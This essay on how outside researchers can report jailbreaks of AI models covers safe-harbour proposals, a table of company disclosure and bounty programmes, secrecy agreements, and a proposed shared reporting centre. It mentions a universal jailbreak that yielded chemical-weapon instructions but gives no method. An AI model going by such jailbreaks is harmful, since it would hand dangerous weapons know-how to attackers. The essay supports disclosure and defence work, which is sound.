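In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked providers to offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, providers would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The technical one would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Providers can't rely on people's own claims to be researchers, because the hackers in Anthropic's espionage case posed as security testers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal against bans.

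A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, programmes at each company that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the people who submit them, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. A shared centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because one that works on one company's model often works on another's.

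Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed what the companies offered in August 2026.

| Company | How an outsider could report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | An open programme with no payment and no secrecy agreement; researchers may publish after agreeing on the timing |
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme by application, with a secrecy agreement that covers even repaired jailbreaks |
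| OpenAI, for the same weapons | A bounty programme by application, with a secrecy agreement that covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Excluded from their disclosure programmes; Google relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address |

Barton-Cooper tried the last of these in October 2025. He sent evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is unsuitable for them. But its feedback form lets users report only a single bad answer, not describe a method, and Google doesn't promise to act on the feedback.

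Bounty programmes get reports to the right people and pay for some of the work. Their secrecy agreements are reasonable until the provider has fixed the flaw, because an earlier leak could help attackers. After that, secrecy mostly protects the company's reputation, and it can stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what’s wrong with them", perhaps without pay. Some people post their jailbreaks on X instead of signing.

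Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has had his own reports ignored and Gleave's organisation tests models for several of these companies. But the difference between Anthropic's two programmes supports their argument. The open programme covers only hacking, although help with a biological weapon is at least as serious, and Anthropic set it up after the government had shut down Fable 5. Outside pressure seems to explain the difference better than the level of danger does.

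Companies may also prefer not to know about attacks because, as legal scholars warned in 2024, a written report of a dangerous jailbreak could later help someone who sues the developer for negligence. A safe harbour for researchers does not reduce this risk, because it protects the person who sends the report, not the company that receives it. An independent centre would make reports harder to ignore, because it would have its own record of when the company was told.

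Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a centre of this kind to check and grade jailbreaks, warn every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. In the meantime, they ask that companies let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and that companies publish the standards they use to grade reports. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a step towards such a centre in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Companies don't have to take part, so they can ignore these reports just as they can ignore emails.
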